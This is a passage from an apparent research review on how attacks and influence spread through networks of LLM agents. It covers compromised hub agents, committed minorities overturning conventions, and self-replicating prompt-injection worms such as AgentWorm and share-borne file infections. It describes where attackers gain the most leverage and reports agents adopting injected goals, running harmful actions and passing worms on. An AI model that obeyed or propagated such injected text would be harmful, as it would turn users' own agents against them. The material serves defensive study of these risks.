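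The researchers weighted each agent's verdict by its confidence and varied how much an agent relied on its own view. A GPT-4o hub was right 69% of the time when it used only the other agents' views, 77% when it used only its own, and 82% when it used both but gave its own extra weight. A supervisor that only tallies its workers' opinions therefore adds little protection.

Denser flat teams reached agreement sooner. GPT-4o agents with two neighbours took 5.1 rounds on average and were right 79% of the time, while those connected to everyone, with the same extra weight on their own views, took 3.4 rounds and were right 85% of the time. Han and colleagues report only that standard errors were below 0.09, so differences of a few points may be noise. They warn that dense connections also produce "wrong-but-sure" cascades, in which an early majority is mistaken and the rest quickly join it with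 high confidence. Average accuracy can hide these cases, and an attacker who created a false early majority would benefit from the same speed.

Hubs can also emerge without anyone planning them. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), agents in networks of 100 decided how strongly to connect to one another. When agents differed only in their underlying model, the stronger models usually became more central. When they had different roles, the role could matter more than the model. Agents told to explain answers became more influential than agents told to verify them, even when the verifiers used a stronger model. Some of this concentration came from the experiment's software, which offered agents of the more prominent type as partners more often.

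Zhang and Krishnamurthy then kept the connections fixed and tracked how information spread through the network over five rounds. False statements from central agents spread faster and reached more of the network than those from peripheral agents, which often did not spread at all. Correct evidence also spread better from the centre. Reducing the influence of the dominant agents slightly improved answers when those agents were less reliable than the others, but made answers worse when they were more reliable. Flattening a hierarchy can therefore make its answers worse if the hub is honest and competent.

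### Do later agents correct an early error?

The two studies also reached opposite results for chains, which were the least safe structure in Huang and colleagues' tests and the safest in Yu and colleagues' tests on factual questions. The attacker's place at the end of the chain explains part of the difference, but the agents' work also differed. In Yu and colleagues' chain, messages travelled both ways and all six agents answered the same question. In Huang and colleagues' chains, the corrupted agent wrote the program, and the agents after it had no program of their own to compare with it.

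*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) measured how much influence the first agent has on later agents that have their own evidence. Chains of three agents considered whether voters should recall 32 Taiwanese officials in 2025. Every agent read the same background material, but only the first also saw ten real social media comments, most of them in favour of recall. Each agent passed its opinion and reasons to the next. On a scale from −1 to +1, the comments shifted the first agent's opinion towards recall by 0.171, the second's by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078, a fall of 54% over two handoffs.

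The later agents moved back towards what the background material implied, and they corrected more when the opinion they received was further from their own reading. Most of the remaining influence came from the written reasons. When agents passed on only their opinion and confidence, the opinions of the second and third agents drifted 0.021 from their own reading of the evidence, compared with 0.097 when reasons were included. Showing the comments to all three agents preserved more of the shift.

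Distance therefore helps when agents can check a claim against something. The outdated notice that Xie and colleagues planted was about the project's own data, and it did not fade in the same way as it moved down their chains. Even when evidence was available, some of the early influence survived two handoffs. The first agent in these experiments had also only been persuaded, whereas a compromised agent could push harder or tailor its reasons to survive the next agent's review.

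The choice of model for the exposed position had a large effect. The same comments moved Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.28 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.07. The order of the models in the chain made no detectable difference once Hsu and colleagues compared each chain with an identical one that received no comments.

### Do more connections help the attacker?

Extra links between agents spread an attacker's claims further, but they also let honest agents hear from one another. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that moderately sparse networks usually perform best, because they limit the spread of errors while still letting useful information through.

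The best number of links between agents may depend on whether any agent argues back. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulated discussions of policy statements on five networks of 18 to 42 agents, with connections copied from Twitter. A lone persuader always occupied the most-followed position, so the experiments show how a persuader at the hub fares in denser and sparser networks, but not how much worse a compromised hub is than a compromised leaf.

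| | Densest network | Four sparser networks |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that moved towards a lone persuader | 22–52% | 69–83% |
| Agents that moved towards the same persuader when it had a rival | 49–68% | 37–55% |

The ranges cover four language models, and the table counts agents whose belief rose by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Denser networks weakened a lone persuader but helped one whose position a second agent argued against. With a rival, agents ended closer to the model's built-in opinion, so a rival can limit a persuader's effect without making the group neutral.

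These results need caution because only one of the five networks was dense. The researchers also set each agent's starting belief by its closeness to the persuader, so network density may have changed those starting beliefs as well as how agents influenced one another.

An honest supervisor may struggle to notice this kind of influence by reading messages. In the Twitter-based networks, agents openly reversed their position in only 0.18% of messages, although their measured beliefs often shifted. Hsu and colleagues found that only 4.9% of the exposed agents' explanations repeated a claim from the comments. When the explanations repeated no claim, the agents still shifted by 0.147 towards recall and wrote in a more negative tone, but the next agent had no borrowed claim to check.

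## How many committed agents does it take to overturn a convention?

The attackers described so far mostly tried to make honest agents believe something false. To change a convention, the attacker's agents only have to keep using an alternative, because other agents may drop the convention once enough of the agents they deal with stop following it.

Researchers study this with the naming game. In each interaction, two players choose a word without seeing each other's choice. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Players remember their recent interactions, but they earn nothing for agreement across the whole group. Even so, groups usually settle on one word. The researchers then introduce a committed minority that always uses a different word.

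A small example shows why the result can change abruptly. Suppose any two players can meet, and every ordinary player uses whichever word most of its last five partners used. If 10% of the population is committed to a new word, few ordinary players meet three committed partners out of five, and the new word's share of the population levels off at about 11%. If 25% is committed, about a tenth of the ordinary players switch, bringing the share to 33%. Those players help convert others, and the share climbs to 40%, 49%, 61% and eventually 100%. The tipping point in this example is about 16.5% committed.

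### Groups in which everyone can meet

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. Pairs tried to give the same name to a picture of a face, and earned money when they matched. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers' confederates began to promote another. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, only 6% of the other players, on average, were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, most of the others adopted it. Two of the groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name took over only in the group with the extra one.

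The largest committed minority that failed to overturn the convention was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. Centola and colleagues don't expect 25% to apply everywhere. In their model, the critical mass is smaller when people have shorter memories. Earlier estimates ranged from 10% to 40%.

The critical mass varies far more among language models. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 or 48 agents that used letters as names. The critical mass ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% (a majority).

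The number of committed agents needed depended on the model and on which letter the group already used. Each pair of letters had a "strong" one, which groups tended to settle on when they started from scratch, and a "weak" one. Overturning the strong letter took more committed agents than overturning the weak one. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weak letter without any committed agents.

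Testing agents one at a time may not reveal which convention is strong. With no history, a Llama 3.1 agent chose the letters Q and M about equally often, but it favored M after failing to match its partner. An agent that had failed twice, most recently by playing Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this accumulate as agents interact.

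### Where the committed agents are

In all these experiments, players met at random, so no position was better than another. Passaro and colleagues put the game on networks. Running a language model for every move of 10,000 agents would have cost too much, so they used response tables from an earlier study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025). An agent that remembers its last five interactions has 1,365 possible memories, including the shorter ones at the start. For each memory, each table gives the probability that the model chooses each word.

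The tables came from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. The eleven word pairs, such as old/young and her/his, came from a benchmark of social stereotypes. On the uneven network, agents had between 4 and 100 links, averaging 8.6. On the more even network, the average was 4.8 and most agents had four or five. For each placement, the table summarises 88 combinations of model, word pair and direction of change.

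| Network | Committed agents placed at | Median critical mass | Mean critical mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | Hubs | 2.6% | 9.0% |
| Uneven | Random positions | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Uneven | Least connected agents | 34.9% | 36.6% |
| More even | Best-connected agents | 6.4% | 14.5% |
| More even | Random positions | 12.8% | 19.0% |
| More even | Least connected agents | 15.4% | 21.3% |

In every combination, the attacker needed no more agents at the best-connected positions than at random ones, and no more at random ones than at the least connected. The advantage of the best-connected positions was much smaller on the more even network, where the least connected positions took about 2.4 times as many agents as the best-connected ones, compared with 13 times on the uneven network.

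The means are higher than the medians because some conventions were very hard to overturn. In 27 conditions, at least 95% of the population had to be committed. In seven of these, all with committed agents in the least connected positions, the convention held until every agent was committed.

### Why hubs count for more

The hubs in these simulations have an advantage because they interact more often. At each step, the simulation picks a link at random and the two agents it connects play the game, so an agent with 50 links plays ten times as often as one with five. The hubs have no special authority, unlike an orchestrator whose workers follow its instructions.

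The chance that an agent's next partner is committed is therefore roughly

$$q=\frac{\text{committed share of population}\times\text{average degree of committed agents}}{\text{average degree of all agents}}$$

On the uneven network, the best-connected 2.5% of agents have about 55 links each. If they are all committed, $q$ is $0.025\times55/8.6$, or about 16%. With random placement, $q$ equals the committed share, and the median critical mass was 16%. If the committed agents are instead the least connected 35%, who have about four links each, $q$ is again about 16%. So the three placements require very different numbers of agents but give the attacker about the same share of interactions.

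The more even network follows the same pattern. A minority of 15.4% with four links each gets about 13% of the interactions, close to the median of 12.8% for random placement. This is only a rough check on medians, and Passaro and colleagues didn't test this explanation for committed minorities. They found that when a population was first forming a convention, hubs reached a given success rate slightly sooner than other agents but needed about eight times as many interactions to do so.

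If the explanation is right, limiting how often each agent can interact would reduce a hub's advantage even if its connections stayed the same.

### What a test without a network can miss

A test in which any agent can meet any other can't measure the advantage of compromising a hub. It can also overestimate the critical mass an attacker needs when placing agents at random. The table gives medians for random placement.

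| Model | Convention to overturn | Everyone can meet | Uneven network | Four links each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Strong | 16.6% | 15.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | Weak | 10.2% | 9.0% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | Strong | 28.8% | 21.1% | 12.8% |
| Phi-4 | Weak | 26.2% | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Strong | 43.5% | 37.1% | 42.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Weak | 23.0% | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 23.7% | 25.6% | 30.7% |
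| Llama 3.1 70B | Weak | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

An attacker who controls 7% of the population can overturn a weak convention among QwQ agents if each agent has only four links, but a test without a network would put the threshold at 23%.

One likely reason is that a sparse network exposes some agents to committed agents far more than others. If 10% of agents are committed and each agent has four links, about 5% of agents have at least two committed neighbours, so they meet a committed partner in at least half of their interactions. These agents may switch early and then influence their other neighbours. If any agent can meet any other, all agents meet committed partners in about 10% of their interactions.

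But the pattern held in only five of the eight rows. Llama's strong conventions were harder to overturn on sparse networks, which reverses the order. QwQ's strong conventions showed no clear trend. Llama's weak conventions were so fragile that topology made no detectable difference. For six word pairs, 1 to 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn the convention.

Some conventions needed no attacker. Llama populations that started out agreeing on "her" or "short" usually abandoned the word by themselves, so protecting the hubs would not have preserved it. (The table leaves out these cases.)

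The network's structure could also determine which convention formed. Choosing between "she" and "he", populations of 100,000 GPT-4o agents settled on "she" in every run when any two agents could interact, and on "he" in every run when each agent had four links. Changing who talks to whom might therefore change a convention without any committed agents, though GPT-4o showed this kind of reversal for only two word pairs and the other models showed none.

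These models are old, and they differ so much that it is risky to apply any of the percentages to newer ones. The game also allows only two words and no arguments. The order of the placements is more likely to carry over, since it held for all four models.

### Indirect routes to a new convention

A convention may be hard to replace with one alternative but easy to replace with another. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured the critical mass for every pair among eight emotion words, using four open-weight models and a mathematical approximation for large populations in which any two agents can meet. In one case, with a DeepSeek model, committed agents making up 3% of the population could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%.

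An attacker may therefore need fewer committed agents to reach a convention by going through an intermediate one. Suppose moving the population from convention A to B directly takes 40% of the agents, moving it from A to C takes 15%, and moving it from C to B takes 20%. If the attacker can use the same committed agents for both steps, 20% is enough. Even if each step needs new agents, the total is 35%.

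Fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate convention needed fewer committed agents in total than changing the convention directly, and longer routes did so even less often. The routes that needed fewer agents tended to pass through the same few conventions, which were easy both to establish and to displace.

Making a third word available could also lower the threshold, even if no committed agent promoted it, though with other combinations of words it raised the threshold. When the committed agents stopped promoting their word too early, the population sometimes settled on the third word instead.

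A high critical mass for switching to one alternative is therefore weak evidence that a convention is secure. Flint and colleagues suggest that defenders map these indirect routes between conventions and watch the conventions that many of them pass through. They also warn that changing the underlying model can change the thresholds, so a test may no longer be valid after an upgrade. Their populations had no network structure, so the results don't show whether a hub would also reduce the number of committed agents needed for an indirect route.

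### When someone pushes back

The committed minorities in these experiments had no organised opposition. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026) studied two rival campaigns, one arguing for a claim and one against it. Each could deliver 250 messages to a population of 30 agents, who also read one another's posts. The recipients were chosen at random, so the experiment tested when to send messages but not which agents to send them to.

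The campaign supporting a disputed claim about economic growth and carbon emissions gained most when the two sides sent their messages at different times. It moved average opinion by 0.15 on a scale from −1 to +1 when it went early and its rival went late, but by only 0.03 when both went late. The opposing campaign generally did better when it matched its rival's timing. Under every pair of schedules, one side could have done better by switching. A defender who issues corrections on a fixed schedule might therefore give an attacker an advantage, though the differences were small and the researchers tested few topics.

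Even without any campaign, opinions also moved towards rejecting false claims and accepting well-supported ones. For the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, this drift accounted for about two-fifths of the change in opinion when both campaigns were active. Someone who only compared opinions before and after would have attributed the whole change to the campaigns.

The campaigners were also language models, and they didn't always argue for their assigned side. Of the messages meant to promote the MMR claim, 97% argued against it. A committed agent in the naming game never changes its choice because software fixes it. An attacker who instructs a language model to campaign can't rely on the same commitment, at least when the evidence contradicts the message. The model may be less likely to resist promoting a convention that looks harmless, such as a file format.

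### Do real agent populations have hubs?

Moltbook, the social platform for agents, is the best-studied example, and attention there is very unequal. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covers its first 12 days. One agent commented on posts by 3,473 others, while no agent received comments from more than 423. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes. The true numbers of connections between agents may be higher, because the researchers could retrieve at most 100 comments per post.

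Other studies found a similar network structure. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) mapped 17,417 agents and found that the top 10% received nearly half of all incoming interactions. The hubs mostly interacted with less connected agents. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also found a sparse network with prominent hubs. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found that agents were on average only 3.4 steps apart.

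But a Moltbook hub differs from a hub in the naming game, where both agents speak and listen in every interaction. Only about 1% of the comment links in Price and colleagues' data ran in both directions. None of the 20 leading commenters was among the 20 agents that attracted the most attention from active commenters. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) examined 1.3 million posts over 40 days and found that 91% of the agents that wrote posts never returned to their own threads. An agent that comments on thousands of posts may therefore reach few of the agents that wrote them.

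Even agents that do interact may not influence each other much. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that Moltbook agents barely adapted their writing to the agents they interacted with, and that no agent stayed influential for long. The platform can still have hubs at any time if different agents fill that role from week to week. A popular account might therefore lose its influence soon after an attacker compromises it.

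An attacker may gain more lasting control through Moltbook's instruction file than through any account. Zerhoudi and colleagues explain that the software behind the platform's agents fetches this file from the server every 30 minutes by default, and the agents then carry out its steps. New rate limits and content filters changed the agents' behaviour at once, but advice such as "upvote good posts" had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. Someone who could alter the file could directly reach far more agents than the most popular account does, even though the file doesn't appear in a network built from comments.

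## What have agent worms shown about where spread starts and how far it goes?

The committed agents in the naming game had to keep using their word until the rest of the population switched. An agent worm takes less effort from the attacker, because every agent it infects starts passing it on. Its reach depends on how many more agents each victim infects.

Researchers have released several worms in test systems and measured how far they spread. The studies provide much less evidence about how the starting point affects spread, because none of them started the same worm at a hub and then at a leaf.

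### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe the growth of an outbreak with the reproduction number, $R$. For agents, it is the average number of further agents that one infected agent infects. If an infected agent's messages reach $c$ uninfected agents and each adopts the worm with probability $p$, then

$$R=c\,p$$

When $R$ is 0.5, ten infected agents infect five more, those five infect two or three, and the outbreak ends at about 20 agents in total. When $R$ is 2, ten infected agents infect 20, those 20 infect 40, and those 40 infect 80. In any large outbreak, $R$ falls and growth slows as fewer uninfected agents remain. The early value of $R$ shows whether a worm can spread widely.

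*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) uses published attack success rates to estimate that one compromised agent could start an outbreak through a channel that ten agents read, even if those agents run the frontier model that best resisted injected text in one benchmark. By the formula above, ten readers are enough if each adopts the worm more than 10% of the time. The outbreak continues only if the new victims also have enough readers.

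Even with $R$ above 1, a worm can die out by chance. Suppose half of all infected agents infect no others and the other half infect three each, so $R$ is 1.5. A worm that starts from one agent then dies out 62% of the time. If it starts from five agents and their outcomes are independent, it dies out only 9% of the time.

### Why uneven networks help a worm persist

Two networks can have the same average number of links per agent but very different reproduction numbers. For example, the average is four both when every agent has four links and when 90% of agents have two links and 10% have 22.

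A worm that arrives at an agent in the first network has three links left to travel along, since it came by the fourth. In the second network, 55% of link ends belong to the hubs, so the worm's next stop is a hub more than half the time. It then has 21 onward links, compared with one at an ordinary agent. The average is $0.55\times21+0.45\times1=12$ onward links, four times as many as in the even network. In general, if $k_i$ is the degree of agent $i$,

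$$R=p\,\frac{\sum_i k_i(k_i-1)}{\sum_i k_i}$$

If each contact succeeds 10% of the time, $R$ is 0.3 in the even network, so the worm dies out, but 1.2 in the uneven one, where it can persist. The formula assumes random links, few short loops and one attempt per link.

The starting point affects whether an outbreak takes off. In a large network with this mix of agents, a worm has about a 35% chance of causing a lasting outbreak if it starts at a hub and about a 4% chance if it starts at an agent with two links. An outbreak that takes off reaches about the same share of the network in both cases. If each contact succeeds half the time, the chances rise to almost 100% and 58%, so the starting point matters less for a more infectious worm.

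Hubs give a worm this boost because they are both easy to infect and able to infect many others. If the agents that read the most are not the ones with the most readers, the boost shrinks or disappears. On Moltbook, the agents that commented most were not the ones that attracted the most attention, so its very unequal network may help a worm less than one would expect from the number of links.

### Spreading without breaking in

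A conventional computer worm typically exploits a software flaw to run its code on another machine, but an agent worm doesn't need one. Its text reaches an agent through a channel the agent is meant to read, and the agent acts on the text with permissions it already has. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) excludes software exploits from its tests, and the attacker has no access to the victims' files or to the language model's internals.

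Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, compare an idea spreading through a team of agents to a computer virus spreading through an organisation's internal network, with agents in place of computers and ordinary language in place of data. Software copies a file exactly, but an agent may reword the text, leave part of it out or refuse to repeat it. An agent worm can therefore weaken as it spreads, and its success varies with the language model.

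A worm can still do harm similar to that of malware, because an agent that can run programs may run harmful ones after reading it, even though nobody broke into the computer.

Three demonstrations from 2024 established the idea:

- **Morris II** spread text between simulated email assistants. The assistants stored incoming emails and drew on them when writing new ones, which could carry the text to the next recipient.
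- **Agent Smith** spread an image through simulated populations of agents that could process pictures. It started in one agent's memory and passed between agents as they interacted in pairs, overriding their safety training.
- **Prompt Infection** spread text through the messages that agents in a multi-agent system sent one another.

Papadopoulos and colleagues note that in earlier attacks that spread through stored memory, the software saved incoming text and images unchanged. It copied them automatically, so the agents didn't have to adopt the idea and decide to share it. Zhang and colleagues add that Morris II ran in a simplified test system and gained no lasting control over the assistants. These demonstrations showed that self-copying text was possible, but did not establish how well it would spread among agents in working software.

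### A worm on a widely used platform

Zhang and colleagues tested their worm on unmodified copies of OpenClaw, open-source software for running personal agents. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. They ran the copies on an isolated network, using five language models. A trial counted as a success only if the infection lasted, the target carried out a harmful action after restarting, and the target then passed the worm on.

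The worm succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. By model, the success rate was 40% for Kimi-K2.5, 56% for both GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super, 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. By channel, it was 82% through add-on packages, 55% through direct messages and 51% through web pages. An adapted version succeeded in 57% of trials with MiniMax-M2.5 on a second platform, Hermes Agent.

The researchers also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops, where a hop is one transmission from agent to agent. Chains averaged 4.8 hops through add-on packages, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. The first two averages might have been higher without the five-hop limit. In direct messages, each agent had to write the text out again, and the instructions became vaguer and less authoritative each time.

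Repeated attempts compromised some agents that the first attempt had not. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate was 54% on the first attempt and 78% within three attempts. The basic cascade model allows only one attempt per link, so it would understate the spread between agents that interact repeatedly.

To estimate the reproduction number, Zhang and colleagues multiplied each model's success rate by five contacts:

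$$R_{\text{Kimi}}=5\times0.40=2.0\qquad R_{\text{MiniMax}}=5\times0.84=4.2$$

The calculation assumes that every agent has five contacts, so it gives the same answer wherever the worm starts and cannot show whether a hub or a leaf is the better starting point.

These estimates may also be too low for spread alone, because an agent can pass on the worm without carrying out the harmful action, and the trials counted such cases as failures. Kimi-K2.5 agents passed it on in 55% of trials, which would give an $R$ of about 2.8.

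Zhang and colleagues then projected the spread across 40,000 agents. If people cleaned up 5% of infected agents in each cycle of interactions, 95–97% of the population would stay infected. If they cleaned up half, 37–58% would. The projections assume that all agents are equally connected and that success rates from an isolated test hold in a large population. An agent that deals with the same five contacts in every cycle would soon have no one new to infect. The researchers expect slower spread in practice, where agents have other messages to handle and people may notice odd requests.

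### Ideas that stall at the second hop

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied "mind viruses", their term for worms that consist of a belief or goal. They gave six agents a shared coding project and 30 turns each. One agent started with instructions to hold and spread a particular belief, and it could only send direct messages. The other five could also edit shared files, run programs and write to memory.

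The experiment compared two topologies. In one, the first agent could message all five others. In the other, it could message only one of them, which could then message the rest. An agent counted as infected only if its final memory file clearly advocated the belief.

Spread was much weaker on the two-hop route. The contact sometimes passed the belief on, but it usually stopped there. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether the starting point matters, and it suggests that an attacker who has to go through one intermediary has a much harder task than one who can reach every agent directly.

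The comparison has two weaknesses, though. The researchers had developed these mind viruses in the topology with direct access, so the viruses may have been poorly suited to the longer route. The first agent also had no other job, while its contact had coding to do and may have put less effort into persuading others.

The result also shows why a count of infected agents can mislead. If the first agent persuades four others directly and none of them persuades anyone, most of the team is infected but the worm cannot sustain itself. The four infections reflect how persuasive the first agent is and how many agents it can reach. Whether the outbreak would continue in a larger population depends on the four converts' own reproduction number, which is zero here.

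Whether an agent adopted a belief also depended on its language model. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash adopted a belief in AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. More capable models seemed more resistant to harmful beliefs, but the models differ in other ways that could explain this. DeepSeek V3.2 recorded no belief in AI welfare, apparently because it failed to write to its memory file, so the measure may have missed some infections.

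In a second experiment, agents met briefly in a chain and lost their working context between sessions. Beliefs could still spread if they led agents to save them in files that lasted from one session to the next. Across the experiments, agents with no assigned task or identity were more susceptible. A short warning in the system prompt also stopped nearly all spread across the experiments. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk.

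### Files that carry an infection between private assistants

Agents can infect one another through shared files, without exchanging messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied personal assistants that each served one person and kept a private memory. Their users shared files such as reports and notes. An assistant that read a corrupted file could store the attacker's text in its memory, then include it in a later file that someone else's assistant would read.

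The main experiments simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people in settings such as software engineering, healthcare and planning social events. Each simulation started with one corrupted file, and all the assistants used the same language model. Later simulations were larger, with 30 people and three corrupted files. In the table, an assistant counts as infected if it had stored the attacker's goal, even if it had lost the instructions to spread it.

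| Model | Assistants infected in small groups | Runs that reached a fourth hop | Early $R$ in large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 1.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 1.6 |

In the large groups, the infection reached 60–80% of GPT-5.6 Luna assistants and at least 77% of those using the other models. The longest chain had eight hops, and many chains stopped only because the simulation ended or every assistant was already infected.

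The reproduction numbers count infections caused by assistants infected in the first 15 time steps. For assistants infected in the next 15 steps, $R$ was below 1 for every model because few uninfected assistants remained. Each early figure is based on only 19 to 30 assistants. Leaving out one assistant that infected 19 others lowers the Kimi-K2.6 estimate from 2.1 to about 1.4.

AgentWorm's estimated $R$ of 2.0 to 4.2 covers one cycle of interactions with five assumed contacts, while the file-sharing study counted infections until the simulation ended. In the AgentWorm projection, an infected agent keeps infecting others until someone cleans it up, so the total per infection would be far higher than 4.2. The roughly twofold difference between the two studies' figures therefore understates how much more infectious AgentWorm is projected to be.

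Assistants' exposure to corrupted files limited the spread more than their resistance did. After reading a corrupted file, an uninfected assistant adopted the attacker's goal 69% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna and every time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But only 18–55% of the files that uninfected assistants read were corrupted, depending on the model. In the large groups, the number of infected assistants grew by roughly one every two steps, because an infected assistant's files typically took about ten steps to infect another assistant.

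Most assistants also needed only one exposure. Of those infected after the start, 90% had read only one file known to be corrupted. That makes this worm a simple contagion, so a single link between two groups could be enough to spread it from one to the other.

In the main experiments, an outside server run by the attacker kept the copied text intact. Without the server, the infection faded, mainly because assistants left the text out of new files. Infected assistants omitted it from 32% of the files they wrote at the first hop and from about 65% at the second and third. The high infection rates therefore apply to assistants that can contact outside servers freely.

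### A few agents do most of the spreading

Across the 12 large simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the 20% of infected assistants that spread the virus most caused 69% of transmissions, while 53% infected no one else. Epidemiologists call this pattern, in which a few cases cause most of the infections, superspreading. Some assistants were infected late and had little time to spread the virus, but that explains only part of the pattern. Among those infected in the first 30 steps, 43% still infected no one.

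The researchers measured the unevenness with a dispersion parameter, $k$. If $R$ is the average number of infections per agent, the variance is

$$\text{variance}=R+\frac{R^2}{k}$$

A small $k$ means that a few agents cause many infections and most cause few or none. The value of $k$ was 0.37 for Kimi-K2.6 and 0.62 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, similar to the estimates of about 0.1 to 0.6 for SARS and COVID-19. GPT-5.6 Luna showed no superspreading, and none of its agents infected more than three others.

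An uneven network can raise a worm's $R$ because the worm reaches hubs. But if two worms have the same $R$, the one that relies on a few superspreaders is more likely to die out before it infects any of them.

The study's findings about network position concern when assistants became infected, whether they did, and how many others they infected:

- **When:** In 11 of the 12 runs, assistants whose files had more readers tended to become infected earlier. These assistants also had earlier and more frequent turns, which explains at least part of the difference.
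- **Whether:** Among assistants with at least five turns, 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the others became infected.
- **How many others:** The three biggest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 others directly. Each had the most widely read files in its simulation, and two of them held a corrupted file from the start.

Having many readers therefore didn't make an assistant easier to infect, but it let some infected assistants spread the worm much further. This fits the idea that a widely read agent is a valuable starting point, but the researchers didn't test that idea by comparing widely read starting assistants with little-read ones. They chose the starting assistants at random, provided they were far apart. Every large simulation produced an outbreak, although four of the 36 starting assistants never became infected.

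Extra starting points mostly served as backups in case others failed to spread. In 10 of the 12 simulations, more than half of the infected assistants could be traced to a single corrupted file. The leading outbreak could also change. One outbreak stalled for 23 steps, then infected five more assistants because corrupted files were still in circulation.

In this setting, it may be more useful to track files than agents. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one file written at step 5 infected 14 assistants over the next 41 steps. Counting the later infections that stemmed from those, the file accounted for 22 of the 30 infections in that simulation. In another simulation, the first assistant to read a corrupted file resisted it, but three later readers didn't, and most of the outbreak came from them. An attacker may therefore not need to compromise a widely read agent if they can place text in a document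 that many agents read.

In the small groups, measures of network structure such as density, average degree and number of readers had almost no correlation with the share of assistants infected (−0.05 to +0.07 across the four models combined). The individual models differed, as infections rose with the number of connections for GPT-OSS-120B but fell for GPT-5.6 Luna. However, the researchers had built every group so that the infection could reach all its members, so structure had little chance to block it.

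### Does harmful content spread less?

In the teams of coding agents that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied, concern for whales or for the welfare of AI systems spread among agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Beliefs in the supremacy of AI or of one country spread among the Gemini agents but not the Haiku agents. An attacker who wants agents to do harm may therefore be unable to use the text that spreads most easily.

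The file-sharing study found a smaller effect. When goals that would weaken security or falsify records replaced mostly harmless ones, such as a preference for a brand of drink, the share of assistants infected fell from 38% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Luna and only from 98% to 91% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of runs that reached a fourth hop fell further, from 24% to 8% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 76% to 39% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Small differences at each hop multiply along a chain, so a modest increase in resistance can protect distant agents more than nearby ones.

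The success of Zhang and colleagues' worm appears to have depended on what it did to its victims, although they concluded that it did not. The overall success rate was 69% when the worm collected information about the computer, 62% when it wasted computing resources and 57% when it took orders from a remote server. For GLM-5 agents infected through direct messages, the rate was 62% when it collected information and 16% when it took orders from a server.

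### Self-copying text in OpenAI's training

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its model GPT-Red had found self-replicating prompt injections in simulated environments. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company trained the model to find weaknesses in other models so that it can fix them before wider release. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that agents copied the injected text into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls.

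According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report, OpenAI found the injections in June during GPT-5.6's adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks so that it learns to resist them. The published examples worked on versions of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. One spread through messages in Slack, a workplace chat service, after leading the agent through several steps that looked relevant to its task. At the time of the report, OpenAI had found no sign of such attacks in real incidents. It was including self-replication in the training of future models and expected them to resist such attacks better.

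These examples show that self-copying text can work on models from a leading developer. They don't provide a reproduction number, and a reply that contains the text doesn't mean the next agent has been infected. OpenAI had also set self-copying as a goal for the attacking model, so the examples don't show how often such text would arise if no one were looking for it.

A prompt injection becomes a worm only if the agents that obey it also pass it on. Ordinary injections have already appeared in places that many agents read. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts on Moltbook within 72 hours that contained instructions aimed at AI readers.

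### Outbreaks without an attacker

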